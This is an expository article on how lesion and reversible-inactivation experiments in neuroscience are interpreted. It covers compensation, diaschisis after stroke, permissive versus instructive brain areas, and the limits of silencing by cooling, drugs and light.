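# Compensation, diaschisis and acute versus chronic inactivation in the brain

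## What lesion experiments infer and how timing changes the inference

In a lesion experiment, researchers try to learn what a part of the brain does by removing it and observing which behaviours fail. A lesion is the permanent destruction of brain tissue by accident, disease or experiment. Researchers also use inactivation, or silencing, for this purpose, which reversibly suppresses activity in an area by cooling, drugs, light or engineered receptors. Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, trace the surgical version of the lesion experiment to Jean Pierre Flourens in the 1820s. Later in the nineteenth century, Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke located language areas from patients' deficits. In the twentieth century, Brenda Milner and colleagues studied H.M., who had severe trouble forming new memories after surgeons removed part of his temporal lobes, mainly the hippocampus. *How to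 Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* recounts that researchers inferred from his case that the hippocampus plays a crucial role in acquiring new memories.

Lesion-symptom mapping, which compares the sites of damage and the symptoms of many patients, remains a foundational way to relate structure to function, according to *Beyond one-to-one mappings* (2026). But the results are hard to interpret because the rest of the brain changes after the damage. Connected areas may work badly for a few hours or days, neurons readjust, the subject practises, and other circuits may take over the task. The same damage can therefore produce a severe deficit on the first day and none a month later, and researchers disagree about which result shows what the area does.

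### The inference and its premises

In the simplest lesion argument, an experimenter removes area A, behaviour B disappears, and the experimenter concludes that A contributes to B. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) describes the same inference in silencing experiments, where researchers call a circuit causally "involved" in a behaviour if silencing it has any effect on that behaviour.

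Those two premises are not enough to support the conclusion. The experimenter must also have removed only A, the rest of the brain must have kept working as before, and the test must measure B itself, so that an animal cannot pass it by some other route. Generalising from a few cases also assumes that brains are organised alike. The blog post *Brain lesions and multiple realization* quotes William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, who wrote in 1999 that researchers assume damage to an area in anyone will impair the function that area performs in undamaged brains. The post disputes that description of the field.

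*Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* (Seghier and Price, 2023) expresses the inference in formal logic. The statement L → S means that a lesion L is sufficient to cause a symptom S, so a person without the symptom does not have the lesion (∼S → ∼L). Because damage elsewhere in the same system may have the same effect, the statement does not imply that everyone with the symptom has the lesion (S → L), or that everyone without the lesion is free of the symptom (∼L → ∼S). If damage to either of two regions X and Y is enough to cause the symptom, then (Lx ∨ Ly) → S, with ∨ for "or". If either region can support the function alone, only joint damage causes the symptom, written (Lx ∧ Ly) → S, with ∧ for "and". This is a case of degeneracy, the capacity of different structures to produce the same output. A researcher who damages X alone in such a brain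 sees no deficit, even if X was performing the function until then.

These rules need to specify when the symptom is tested. A patient who cannot speak in the week after a stroke and speaks normally a year later still has the lesion, so L → S is true of that patient at the first time and false at the second. Seghier and Price therefore add times to the symptom, writing L → (S at time 1 ∧ ∼S at time 2) for a lesion whose effect has gone by the second test. They also count a lesion as a cause if it makes the symptom more likely, p(S|L) > p(S|∼L), even if it doesn't make it certain. They avoid the word "necessary" and question whether it suits a region whose loss matters only until surviving circuits adapt. Grobstein, whom they quote, was stricter. He held that if a behaviour survives a lesion, the remaining circuitry must be adequate for it, but that losing the behaviour does not prove the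 lost circuitry was necessary, because damage can stop an adequate circuit elsewhere from operating.

### Deficits that mislead and functions that survive

The inference can be wrong because behaviour B may disappear even though A does not compute it, or survive even though A normally does.

A lesion can cause a deficit that is wrongly attributed to the structure it targeted, as happened in research that followed the case of H.M. Bell and Bultitude recount how Mishkin removed the amygdala and hippocampus of monkeys by suction and found a marked loss of recognition memory when he removed both. To reach them, he had to damage the cortex next to them. Later experimenters removed only that cortex and saw a similar loss. When others killed the cells of the amygdala and hippocampus with an injected toxin, which spared the neighbouring cortex and the nerve fibres passing through, the monkeys showed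 no deficit. Damage to passing fibres alone can lead to the same error. Suction lesions of the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobe, impaired monkeys at reversal learning, in which the animal must relearn which choice brings a reward. Toxin lesions that spared the fibres did not, and a small suction lesion aimed at the fibres reproduced the impairment.

Better surgery prevents errors of that sort, but an experimenter who removes exactly A can still attribute a function to it falsely. Brain areas supply one another with activity, so the sudden loss of input from A can stop a connected circuit from performing its own function. Clinicians call a change of function in an undamaged region "diaschisis" when it follows damage to a connected region. Otchy and colleagues use "off-target effects" to mean the disruption of a connected circuit's own function in silencing experiments.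 The spread of the drug or light into neighbouring tissue is a separate problem.

The traditional safeguard is a double dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a different area does the reverse. This pattern rules out a general ill effect of surgery, but each lesion could still act through a different connected circuit. Young, Hilgetag and Scannell built models that reproduced paradoxical lesion effects in orienting systems, and concluded from them that neither single nor double dissociations are a reliable guide to function.

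A behaviour that survives a lesion can be just as misleading, sometimes because the test can be solved in another way. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022) describes animals that had to tell rising from falling sweeps of sound after losing auditory cortex. They were severely impaired when both sweeps covered the same frequencies, but only mildly impaired when the frequencies partly overlapped, because they could then judge each sweep by its first or last pitch instead of its direction. An experimenter who used only the easier sounds would have underestimated the role of auditory cortex in telling the direction of a sweep.

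Sometimes the brain has changed by the time it is tested. The superior colliculus in the midbrain and the frontal eye field in the frontal lobe can both trigger saccades, the quick jumps of the eyes from one point to another. Monkeys that permanently lose one of these structures have only temporary trouble with saccades, whereas monkeys that lose both have lasting trouble. This makes the two pathways look independent. But when experimenters temporarily inactivated the colliculus with lidocaine and stimulated the frontal eye field electrically, the stimulation evoked a saccade in only about half the cases, and the landing points varied abnormally. Bell and Bultitude take this to mean that the surviving structure can compensate, though only after a delay. The result also fits an off-target effect: suddenly inactivating the colliculus may have disturbed brainstem circuits that the frontal eye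 field also needs. If so, the permanent lesions showed the role of the colliculus more accurately than the temporary inactivation, which overstated it.

### How long each process takes

Researchers measure acute effects while an area is inactivated or soon after its loss, and chronic effects once the brain has had days to years to adjust. Between the two, function can return in several ways. In fast compensation, existing connections take over within a single trial, without lasting changes to them. In homeostatic recovery, neurons restore function by readjusting their excitability or the strength of their synapses, without practice of the task. Relearning depends on practice, which changes synapses or the animal's strategy.

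| Term | What happens | Typical timescale |
|---|---|---|
| Fast compensation | Existing connections take over | Milliseconds to seconds |
| Inactivation | An experimenter suppresses activity, which later returns | Milliseconds (light) to several days (some drugs) |
| Acute effect | Behaviour changes before the brain has had time to adjust | From the moment of loss through the first hours or days |
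| Homeostatic recovery | Neurons reset their excitability or synaptic strength | Hours to about a week |
| Relearning | Practice changes synapses or strategy | Days to months |
| Chronic effect | A deficit persists after the brain has adjusted | Days to years |
| Lesion | Tissue dies or an experimenter removes it | Permanent |

The ranges are rough and overlap. Slonina and colleagues cite an experiment in which suppressing inhibitory cells in one layer of cortex upset the balance of excitation and inhibition, and the surrounding circuit restored the balance within milliseconds. Homeostatic recovery takes longer. Otchy and colleagues measured the return of spontaneous activity in a songbird area that had lost one of its inputs, and found a time constant of about 3.4 hours, the time in which roughly 63 per cent of the lost activity comes back. Relearning can take only days. Quintana, Bounds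 and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity*, cite a study in which mice recovered a whisker task within about two days of losing the relevant cortex, but only through experience with the task. A recovery time of two days could therefore reflect either homeostatic recovery or relearning.

Lesion and silencing studies also usually test behavior at different times. Animals need a few days to a few weeks to recover from surgery before testing. Patients usually meet a researcher days, weeks or years after their injury, partly because they are drowsy at first and want to see their families. Silenced animals perform the task within minutes, or within the same second if the experimenter uses light. When a lesion study and a silencing study disagree, the difference may therefore reflect when the test took place as well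 as how the area was removed. Slonina and colleagues note that impairments are often at their worst in the short term. Researchers who test early are thus more likely to attribute a connected circuit's function to A, while those who test late are more likely to miss a function that A had before the damage. In Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics (the control of neurons with light), similarly says that the brain operates on several timescales, so any one manipulation may show only part of how it works.

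### Permissive and instructive areas

Otchy and colleagues describe an area's contribution to behaviour as permissive or instructive, a distinction they borrow from the study of genetic and molecular networks. A circuit is permissive if a behaviour acutely requires its activity but the circuit provides no essential information for the underlying computations or memories. An instructive area supplies information or computation that the behaviour depends on and that is "not otherwise available" to the circuits producing it. Quintana and colleagues describe how an area could be permissive by supplying a steady, or tonic, level of excitation or inhibition that sets the sensitivity of the circuit downstream.

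Each label describes an area's role in a particular behaviour. Otchy and colleagues consider the songbird nucleus Nif permissive for singing a song the adult bird already knows, but they point out that young birds need Nif to learn a song by imitation.

Suppose that A normally supplies the information for a task, and that a second circuit has the same information but does not ordinarily use it. If "not otherwise available" is read strictly, A is not instructive, because the information exists elsewhere. Quintana and colleagues use the term more loosely, counting an area as instructive if the animal relies on it by default, even when an accessory circuit can replace it. By their usage, an animal may recover completely from the loss of an instructive area. Slonina and colleagues raise a related doubt about the proposal that recovery from a permanent lesion marks an area as permissive. Given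 how much brains and behaviour can change, they think it likely that other circuits could take over the role of an area that was initially instructive.

### A worked example

A small model with invented numbers shows why the behaviour alone does not settle the question. Circuit B fires, producing behaviour B, when its total input reaches a threshold of 10. It receives a task input of 7 when a cue appears, and area A adds a tonic drive of 4 with or without the cue. The total is therefore 11 when the cue appears, so B fires and the animal responds. Without the cue, B receives only the 4 from A and stays silent.

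Now an experimenter silences A. The cue still gives B an input of 7, but B's threshold is 10, so the behaviour disappears. A was permissive, meaning it helped B reach threshold but carried no information about the cue, so none of that information has been lost. Over the next day or two, B's neurons, which have been firing too little, lower their threshold to 6. An input of 7 is now enough, and the behaviour returns without any practice.

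The same quantities can describe an instructive area. Suppose B now receives the 7 as constant background on every trial, while A sends its 4 only when the cue appears. The intact circuit again fires at 11, and silencing A again leaves 7 and abolishes the behaviour. This time a threshold of 6 would not help, because B would fire on every trial, whether or not the cue appeared. The animal needs another source of information about the cue. A third circuit, C, also responds to the cue, but its connection to B is at first too weak to have any effect. Rewarded practice strengthens that connection until C delivers 4, and the behaviour returns.

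| State | A permissive: input with cue / without | A instructive: input with cue / without |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, threshold 10 | 11 / 4: correct | 11 / 7: correct |
| A silenced, threshold 10 | 7 / 0: no response | 7 / 7: no response |
| A still absent, threshold 6 | 7 / 0: correct | 7 / 7: responds on every trial |
| A still absent, threshold 10, C trained | (not needed) | 11 / 7: correct |

Otchy and colleagues simulated a more realistic version of the permissive half of the example. They modelled a songbird circuit as a chain of neurons that pass activity from one to the next. Removing an outside input kept many neurons below threshold, so activity travelled slowly and often died out before the end of the chain. Lowering the thresholds restored the sequence, as did adjusting the neurons' input resistance or synaptic strength. The simulation shows that such a mechanism is sufficient,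 but the researchers say they cannot exclude others.

In both versions of the worked example, an observer who records only behaviour sees success, then failure, then success. If the experimenter withholds the task after removing A, performance should recover in the threshold version but not in the learning version. The versions may also differ when A returns and the experimenter silences it again. A circuit whose threshold has stayed at 6 no longer needs A, so the second silencing should have no effect. Quintana and colleagues base a three-stage silencing design on this prediction and treat a renewed deficit as evidence that A is instructive. The absence of a deficit is harder to interpret, because if C's stronger connection to B outlasts the return of A, a second silencing will do no harm in the instructive version either.

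## Measurements of undamaged regions after focal brain damage

Electrodes or a brain scan can show whether an undamaged region, like circuit B in the worked example, has gone quiet and whether its activity returns. Nineteenth-century physicians had to infer this from behaviour. In 1861 John Call Dalton described pigeons that lost their coordination after damage to the cerebellum and then recovered it. According to Finger, Koehler and Jagella (2004), in *The Monakow Concept of Diaschisis*, he considered whether the rest of the cerebellum had taken over the work of the lost parts or had recovered from a temporary depression caused by the damage.

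### Von Monakow's theory and later definitions

Constantin von Monakow, a neurologist in Zurich, based his theory of diaschisis on temporary depression of undamaged regions. He introduced the term, from the Greek for splitting, in 1902 and gave his fullest account of it in 1914. He proposed that an injury suddenly deprives neurons elsewhere of input and that they then lose their excitability, a state he called "functional standstill". In his account, this happens only where fibres from the injured area enter intact grey matter, so the effects are specific, such as a loss of voluntary movement in one leg. Swelling and poor circulation can add to these effects, but von Monakow distinguished them from diaschisis because they also disturb breathing, pulse and consciousness. He also ruled out active inhibition as the cause. He thought diaschisis wears off passively, usually within hours or days,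 and that the patient recovers without any region taking on a new function.

The theory explained why some right-handed people briefly lose their speech after damage to the right hemisphere, which does not normally control it. It also led von Monakow to distrust early symptoms as a guide to where functions are located. He thought researchers should rely on the symptoms left after diaschisis had passed, and that even these could partly reflect changes in distant areas. He later allowed for diaschisis that was permanent or that developed slowly. Finger and colleagues note that the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber and others thought such additions made the theory less elegant. The additions also made it harder to refute, since almost any course of recovery now fitted it.

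In *Diaschisis* (2014), Carrera and Tononi draw four criteria from von Monakow and later work, including a 1986 review by Dennis Feeney and Jean-Claude Baron: a focal lesion, a loss of excitability at a distance, an interruption of the connections between the two sites, and a clinical effect that diminishes with time. A scan that shows a lesion and a region of low activity elsewhere is therefore not enough to establish diaschisis by these criteria. Carrera and Tononi widen the definition to include increases in activity and changes in connectivity, but still require the remote change to correlate with behaviour and to tend towards normal. Imaging researchers often use the word more loosely for any drop in metabolism or blood flow at a distance from a lesion, whether or not it affects the patient.

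Carrera and Tononi distinguish four main types:

| Type | What changes away from the lesion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Focal, at rest | A region uses less energy while the person is idle | Low metabolism in the cerebellum after a stroke in the cortex |
| Functional | A region responds abnormally to a task or stimulus | A cerebellum that looks normal at rest but responds weakly when the hand moves |
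| Connectional | The coupling between two regions of a network changes | Weaker correlation between the left and right parietal cortex |
| Connectomal | The organisation of the brain-wide network changes | Groups of regions become isolated after the loss of a hub between them |

Whether a region appears healthy can depend on how researchers test it. *Compensatory Relearning Following Stroke* describes rats with small strokes whose thalamus had normal activity at rest but did not respond as expected to stimulation.

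Cathy Price and colleagues (2001) studied four patients with damage to Broca's area and found weak activity in an undamaged temporal region during reading. In one of those patients, the same region became active during a task about word meaning. Price and colleagues called this pattern "dynamic diaschisis". The region could evidently still work, but only when its input came from somewhere other than the damaged area.

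### Crossed cerebellar diaschisis

The best-known example of diaschisis at rest appears in the cerebellum after a stroke on the opposite side of the brain. Neurons in the left cerebral cortex send excitatory axons to the pons, in the brainstem. Neurons there send axons across the midline to the right cerebellum, where they excite granule cells, which in turn excite Purkinje cells, the output neurons of the cerebellar cortex. A stroke in the left cortex, or in the fibres below it, removes the excitation at the start of this pathway, so the pons excites the right cerebellum less. Neurons in the right cerebellum then fire less and need less glucose and oxygen, and blood flow there falls.

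Baron and colleagues first reported crossed cerebellar diaschisis in 1981, and *Diaschisis and Neurobehavior* describes their finding as a parallel fall in blood flow and oxygen uptake. It is common. *Fronto–Cerebellar Diaschisis and Cognitive Dysfunction after Pontine Stroke* cites a study that found low cerebellar blood flow in 58 per cent of 55 patients with strokes above the cerebellum. But blood-flow scans may underestimate the loss of cerebellar activity, because Carrera and Tononi cite recordings in which the firing of Purkinje cells fell significantly more than local blood flow.

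Researchers disagree about whether these changes in undamaged regions matter to the patient. *Crossed cerebellar diaschisis and brain recovery after stroke* (1995) reports scans of 47 patients within 72 hours of a stroke in the middle cerebral artery's cortical territory. Blood flow differed between the two halves of the cerebellum by an average of 9.8 per cent, compared with almost no difference in 22 healthy people. In the 31 patients scanned again after three months, the asymmetry had not changed, even though they had recovered neurologically. Fifteen of them were also scanned after taking acetazolamide, a drug that widens blood vessels, and the asymmetry again stayed the same. This suggests that vessels on the side with lower flow could still widen, and that flow was low because the tissue needed less blood.

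Patients with a larger asymmetry in the first days were less independent three months later, but the asymmetry no longer predicted their outcome after the researchers adjusted for how much tissue around the stroke had low blood flow. It was still weakly associated with the severity of the initial deficit. The standard example of diaschisis therefore hardly meets the stricter definition, because it persists while the patient recovers. Carrera and Tononi suggest that the pathway may have little behavioural importance, but they also call for finer behavioural tests soon after the stroke.

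### Disrupted connectivity and the deficits of stroke patients

Connectivity has been linked more closely to behaviour. Functional connectivity is the correlation between two regions' signals over time, usually measured with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen. *Breakdown of Functional Connectivity in Frontoparietal Networks Underlies Behavioral Deficits in Spatial Neglect* (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2007) describes 11 patients with spatial neglect after strokes in the right hemisphere, who failed to notice or respond to things on their left. The strokes had damaged part of a ventral attention network, whose connectivity was low early on and did not recover. A dorsal attention network was structurally intact, but the correlation between its left and right parietal areas was also low at first, before later returning to normal. Patients with a greater loss of this correlation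 had worse attention.

This fits the stricter definition much better than the cerebellar findings do, because the change occurred in intact tissue, tracked the deficit and resolved. But there were only 11 patients, and those with damage to the white matter between frontal and parietal cortex had both worse neglect and more disrupted connectivity, so the damaged fibres could have caused both. *Let thy left brain know what thy right brain doeth* (Bartolomeo and Thiebaut de Schotten, 2016) describes a larger study of 23 patients, in which Carter and colleagues (2010) found that weaker connectivity between the hemispheres correlated with missed targets on the side opposite the stroke and with poorer use of the arm.

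In *Disruptions of network connectivity predict impairment in multiple behavioral domains after stroke*, Siegel, Ramsey and colleagues (2016) trained statistical models to predict the impairments of 132 patients from either connectivity or the site of the lesion. Connectivity better predicted impairments of verbal and visual memory, lesion site better predicted those of vision and movement, and both predicted those of attention and language well. Several kinds of deficit were associated with weaker coupling between the two hemispheres and less distinct networks within a hemisphere.

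The difference between memory and movement makes sense if memory depends on many widespread regions, while movement depends heavily on one pathway to the spinal cord. But connectivity can predict a deficit without causing it, since it may also reflect damage that the lesion map misses. A stroke can also delay the blood response in one region, which lowers that region's correlation with others even if the neurons are as well coupled as before. Lesion network mapping, which estimates remote effects from healthy people's connections, avoids this delay problem but does not measure the patient's own connectivity.

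Experimenters can avoid some of these difficulties by silencing a healthy area in an animal. In *The Rhesus Monkey Connectome Predicts Disrupted Functional Networks Resulting from Pharmacogenetic Inactivation of the Amygdala*, Grayson, Bliss-Moreau and colleagues (2016) gave neurons in monkeys' amygdala an engineered receptor, then silenced them with a drug that acts on it. Connectivity changed between the amygdala and cortex, and also between areas of cortex, which the researchers had not silenced. The monkeys had not had a stroke, so neither dead tissue nor a blocked artery can explain the result.

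The direction of the change is harder to predict. In *Increased fMRI connectivity upon chemogenetic inhibition of the mouse prefrontal cortex* (2022), Rocchi, Canella and colleagues silenced the prefrontal cortex of mice in a similar way and found that its connectivity with its targets in the thalamus and cortex rose. They attribute this to slow rhythms, below 4 cycles per second, which grew stronger and more synchronised between the areas. Two regions can thus become more correlated while one sends less information to the other.

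### How a lost input changes a distant region

In the simplest mechanism, seen in the cerebellar pathway, a region loses excitation and its neurons fire less. Homeostatic recovery can then restore activity, as it may have done in Otchy and colleagues' songbirds. But the cerebellar asymmetry persisted for three months, which suggests that such recovery does not always happen or does not restore normal energy use.

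A lesion can also reduce inhibition in the cortex on the opposite side, because many axons that cross between the hemispheres excite inhibitory neurons there. Carrera and Tononi describe animal experiments in which, within minutes of a stroke, the opposite cortex responded more strongly to touch. Over a longer period, strokes alter receptors for GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, in both hemispheres. Bartolomeo and Thiebaut de Schotten cite work in rats in which these changes were prevented by drugs that block NMDA receptors, a type of receptor for the excitatory transmitter glutamate. *Excitatory-Inhibitory Homeostasis and Diaschisis* links such local changes in the balance of excitation and inhibition to altered interactions across the cortex.

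Von Monakow would not have called an overactive region diaschisis. The label is also uncertain in practice, because extra activity in the undamaged hemisphere could be a direct effect of lost inhibition, but it could equally be the hemisphere's attempt at the task. Studies of neglect have produced conflicting results. Some find that attention areas in the left hemisphere are overactive and pull attention to the right, and one group improved patients' performance by suppressing those areas with magnetic pulses. Others find low metabolism in both hemispheres, which rises as patients recover. Bartolomeo and Thiebaut de Schotten think the disagreement may come from timing, since the overactivity appeared in the first weeks and the low metabolism in chronic patients. The Sprague effect, in which a second lesion restores a function that the first one abolished, is an experimental counterpart to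 the excess-inhibition account.

A third possibility is that disconnected cortex falls into a rhythm resembling deep sleep. In deep sleep, cortical neurons alternate between bursts of firing and silence about once a second, producing slow waves in scalp recordings (the electroencephalogram, or EEG). Neurons that have lost much of their excitatory input may fall silent in the same way while the person is awake. Hachinski, Mamelak and Norris, in *Clinical Recovery and Sleep Architecture Degradation*, had by chance recorded a 70-year-old woman's sleep on two nights before she had a stroke. Immediately after the stroke, slow activity increased over the damaged hemisphere only. Other EEG studies that Carrera and Tononi cite found more slow activity over the opposite hemisphere as well.

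Injured tissue near the edge of a stroke can itself produce slow waves, which makes the effect of disconnection hard to isolate. Hemispherotomy, a surgery for severe epilepsy, reduces this problem because it cuts the connections of much or all of one hemisphere but leaves its blood supply in place. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) recorded the EEG of 10 awake children before and after this operation (*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex of awake humans*). They measured how steeply signal power falls as frequency f rises. Power is roughly proportional to 1/f^β, and a larger β means that slow activity dominates. After surgery, β reached values typical of deep sleep in the isolated cortex but matched wakefulness in the connected hemisphere.

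The slow waves persisted for months and years, so cortex that loses nearly all its input does not necessarily return to normal by itself. This is a problem for von Monakow's idea of passive recovery, but the comparison with stroke is limited because surgeons had cut almost every connection in these epileptic brains, whereas most strokes remove only part of a distant region's input.

### Diaschisis and degeneration

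A region with reduced activity may also be losing cells or fibres. An axon cut off from its cell body breaks down over days to weeks, and neurons that have lost their input may shrink or die later. Such degeneration reduces metabolism just as diaschisis does, but dead tissue cannot resume its function. Timing helps distinguish the two. Carrera and Tononi cite studies in which metabolism in the cortex opposite a stroke fell only after days or weeks, while the patients were getting better, and they suspect that degeneration caused the decline. If diaschisis had caused the patients' deficits, metabolism should have been lowest at the start and risen as they improved.

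Counting cells is a more direct way to check whether a region has survived. *Asymmetric and Distant Effects of a Unilateral Lesion* examined the supplementary motor area in macaques after damage to the hand area of the motor cortex, with which it is connected. A stain that marks certain large neurons labelled different numbers of cells in the two hemispheres, but the total number of pyramidal neurons was within the range of intact monkeys. The paper concludes that the cells had probably changed their chemistry and shape rather than died. Structural change in a distant region therefore does not prove degeneration on its own. Activity during a different task, as in Price's patient, is good evidence that a quiet region has survived.

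### Whether remote depression causes the deficit

Reduced activity (depression) in an undamaged region after a stroke may cause part of the deficit. Alternatively, it may accompany a deficit that the lesion causes in another way, or merely indicate how large the lesion is. If the depression is a cause, people who have it should be more likely to have the symptom than people with the same lesion who do not, and relieving the depression should also relieve the symptom. In the notation of Seghier and Price, the first prediction is p(S|L ∧ D) > p(S|L ∧ ∼D), where S is the symptom, L the lesion and D the remote depression.

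The largest early attempt to separate these possibilities found evidence against the causal claim. *Contribution of diaschisis to the clinical deficit in human cerebral infarction* (1995) reported 124 blood-flow scans of 50 patients, made at medians of about 1, 7 and 95 days after a stroke. The scans showed low flow at 168 remote sites, but it correlated too little with the clinical measures to suggest an effect beyond that of the stroke, and it showed little tendency to resolve as patients improved. In several cases where the two did correlate, the paper attributed both to the lesion. *High resolution SPECT, small deep infarcts and diaschisis* (Bowler, Costa and colleagues, 1992) had also found no significant correlation in 18 patients with small, deep strokes. However, both studies measured blood flow at rest and would have missed regions that fail only during a task.

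Individual cases of damage below the cortex support the causal claim. Carrera and Tononi describe a patient with a stroke in the left anterior thalamus who had severe amnesia and low metabolism in the posterior cingulate cortex, to which that part of the thalamus projects. Patients with strokes on both sides of the thalamus can become as apathetic as people with damage to the medial frontal lobe, and have low blood flow there. Bartolomeo and Thiebaut de Schotten add that two deep strokes may look alike on a scan but have very different outcomes, depending on their effect on distant cortex. This is the comparison the inequality requires, but low flow has a second explanation. The narrowed artery that caused the deep stroke may also reduce blood flow to the cortex, and older scans could miss small areas of dead cortex. In either case, poor circulation would have affected the cortex directly,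 not only through the loss of its input.

Animal experiments allow better controls, and one shows that an apparent remote deficit can have another source. Chaudhary and Rema (2018), in *Deficits in Behavioral Functions of Intact Barrel Cortex Following Lesions*, trained rats to judge the width of a gap in the dark with their whiskers before jumping across it. They then removed the whisker area of cortex on one side. As expected, the rats did badly with the whiskers that send signals to the removed area. At the widest gaps, they also had lasting trouble with the whiskers that send signals to the intact side. Diaschisis could explain this, but undamaged rats had comparable trouble when the experimenters trimmed the whiskers on one side of the face. The intact cortex may therefore have been working normally with half the information it had used in training.

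The strongest test is to relieve the depression and see whether function returns. *Amphetamine, Haloperidol, and Experience Interact to Affect Rate of Recovery after Motor Cortex Injury* (Feeney, Gonzalez and Law, 1982) describes such an experiment in rats that had trouble walking along a narrow beam after their motor cortex was removed on one side. A single dose of amphetamine 24 hours after the injury immediately sped up recovery, and the benefit lasted. Haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, cancelled this benefit and slowed recovery when given alone. Feeney later argued that amphetamine relieves diaschisis by increasing the release of noradrenaline in undamaged regions. The speed of the effect supports this explanation, because new connections have little time to grow within a few hours.

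In the same experiment, amphetamine did not help rats restrained for eight hours after the dose. If the drug had simply restored excitability to depressed regions, these rats should have improved too. The need for movement suggests that amphetamine enhanced relearning, or that depressed circuits recover only when the animal uses them.

In a first trial in people, *Evidence that amphetamine with physical therapy promotes recovery of motor function in stroke patients*, Crisostomo, Duncan and colleagues (1988) gave eight patients physiotherapy with either one dose of amphetamine or a placebo, and those on the drug moved better the next day. Two larger trials found no difference in motor recovery between the drug and a placebo. Gladstone, Danells and colleagues (2006) gave 71 patients ten sessions of physiotherapy with one or the other in *Physiotherapy Coupled With Dextroamphetamine for Rehabilitation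 After Hemiparetic Stroke*. Goldstein, Lennihan and colleagues (2018) tested 64 patients in *Effect of Dextroamphetamine on Poststroke Motor Recovery*, with six sessions spaced four days apart.

These trials give doctors little reason to prescribe amphetamine after a stroke, but they do not settle whether diaschisis causes deficits. Patients started treatment days or weeks after their strokes, whereas the rats received the drug after one day. More importantly, the trials measured movement but did not establish that the drug had raised activity in depressed regions, and if it had not, they did not test the causal claim.

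Stimulating the depressed region directly comes closer to such a test. In *Neuron type-specific optogenetic stimulation for differential stroke recovery in chronic capsular infarct*, researchers damaged the fibres below the cortex in animals and scanned glucose use to find depressed areas in the sensorimotor cortex. They then stimulated the cortex with light for two weeks. The depressed area shrank when the light acted on excitatory neurons or on a class of inhibitory neurons, but not significantly when it acted on neurons of all types. In the two groups where it shrank, animals with more normal metabolism had improved more in behaviour. This intervention is better evidence for a causal role than a correlation in untreated patients. However, stimulation could have strengthened surviving connections, which would improve behaviour and raise metabolism together even if the earlier depression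 had done no harm.

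## Reversible silencing by cooling, drugs and light

An experimenter who silences a brain area with cold, a drug or light can restore it afterwards, often several times in the same animal, and compare behaviour with and without it. The experimenter can also test whether a distant region recovers when its input returns, which is impossible after a stroke because the damage can't be undone. The methods stop neurons in different ways, so they differ in how much tissue they silence and whether they also block signals in axons that only pass through the area.

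### Cooling

A neuron signals by firing an action potential, or spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along its axon to a synapse, where the axon releases a transmitter that changes the voltage of the next neuron. Cold weakens synapses before it stops spikes. Volgushev, Vidyasagar and colleagues (2000), in *Synaptic transmission in the neocortex during reversible cooling*, recorded from 32 neurons in slices of rat visual cortex at temperatures between 35 and 7 °C. As the slices cooled to about 20 °C, responses to synaptic input grew in some cells and shrank in others. With further cooling, they shrank in all cells. Spikes stopped completely only well below 10 °C. Electrodes 0.5 to 1.5 millimetres from the recorded cells could still trigger responses at 9 °C, so at least some axons were still conducting. Axons passing through moderately cooled cortex may therefore keep carrying signals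 after the local synapses have weakened, although the experiment did not test such axons separately.

Cooling also makes neurons easier to excite before it silences them. Potassium leaking out of a neuron normally keeps its voltage well below the threshold for a spike. Cold reduces the potassium current much more than the sodium current that produces the spike, so the resting voltage rises by about 1.3 millivolts per degree of cooling. In seven of ten cells, a stimulus too weak to cause a spike at about 30 °C caused one when the cell was cooled, typically to between 18 and 24 °C. Further cooling keeps the voltage so high that the neuron can no longer fire, a state called depolarisation block.

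Cortex is coldest next to the cooling device and warmer further away, so an experiment can silence some cells while making others overexcitable. Volgushev and colleagues estimate that a plate at 0 °C on the surface silences tissue only within about 2 millimetres, and that a zone containing both silent and overexcitable cells surrounds the silenced tissue. They think a plate at 10 °C or warmer does not reliably silence even the cortex beneath it.

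Cooke, Goldring and colleagues (2012) consider milder cooling sufficient. In *Fabrication of an inexpensive, implantable cooling device for reversible brain deactivation*, they put the drop needed to abolish activity at 15 to 20 °C, which would bring mammalian cortex from 37 °C to about 20 °C. The two groups may disagree partly because they define silence differently. Cooled neurons fire fewer spikes in succession, so an area may have little output at 20 °C even if an electric shock can still make its neurons fire. But Volgushev and colleagues also cite recordings from living animals in which responses to visual stimuli usually disappeared below 10 °C and persisted in some cells at 5 °C. Temperature alone is therefore weak evidence that an area is silent, so experimenters also need to record from it.

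### Drugs, light and engineered receptors

Muscimol mimics the inhibitory transmitter GABA. It activates GABA-A receptors on the neuron's cell body and dendrites, letting in chloride and keeping the neuron from reaching threshold. Axons that pass through the area from cell bodies elsewhere continue to conduct. Lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, blocks the sodium channels that produce spikes, including those in axons, so it also silences passing fibres. As with the suction lesions of orbitofrontal cortex, the resulting deficits can be wrongly attributed to the loss of the area itself.

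Drugs are especially useful for silencing deep structures and very small volumes, according to Cooke and colleagues. But a drug continues to spread and break down after the injection, so the silenced volume keeps changing and is hard to reproduce in the next session. Slonina and colleagues note that muscimol spreads widely, whereas GABA spreads very little.

To silence neurons with light, experimenters make some neurons produce a light-sensitive protein. They can put an excitatory protein into inhibitory neurons, which then suppress the excitatory neurons around them, or put an inhibitory protein into the excitatory neurons themselves. *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared both approaches in mice. Exciting the inhibitory neurons removed more than 80 per cent of the excitatory neurons' spikes near the beam. Light-driven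 pumps in the excitatory neurons needed roughly ten times as much light power for a similar effect. A light-gated chloride channel in the excitatory neurons needed the least power, but brighter light also caused a brief burst of firing, probably by exciting axons.

With either approach, the silenced region extended beyond the light. Blue light fell to half its strength 0.135 millimetres to the side of the beam, yet excitatory neurons a millimetre away fired less, even when the light there was too weak to activate inhibitory neurons. Li and colleagues attribute this to the loss of excitation from silenced neighbours. This spread resembles diaschisis on a very small scale and limits the method's precision to about a millimetre in a mouse brain 10 millimetres long. The end of the silencing was also less precise because neurons typically fired more than normal for a time after the light went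 off.

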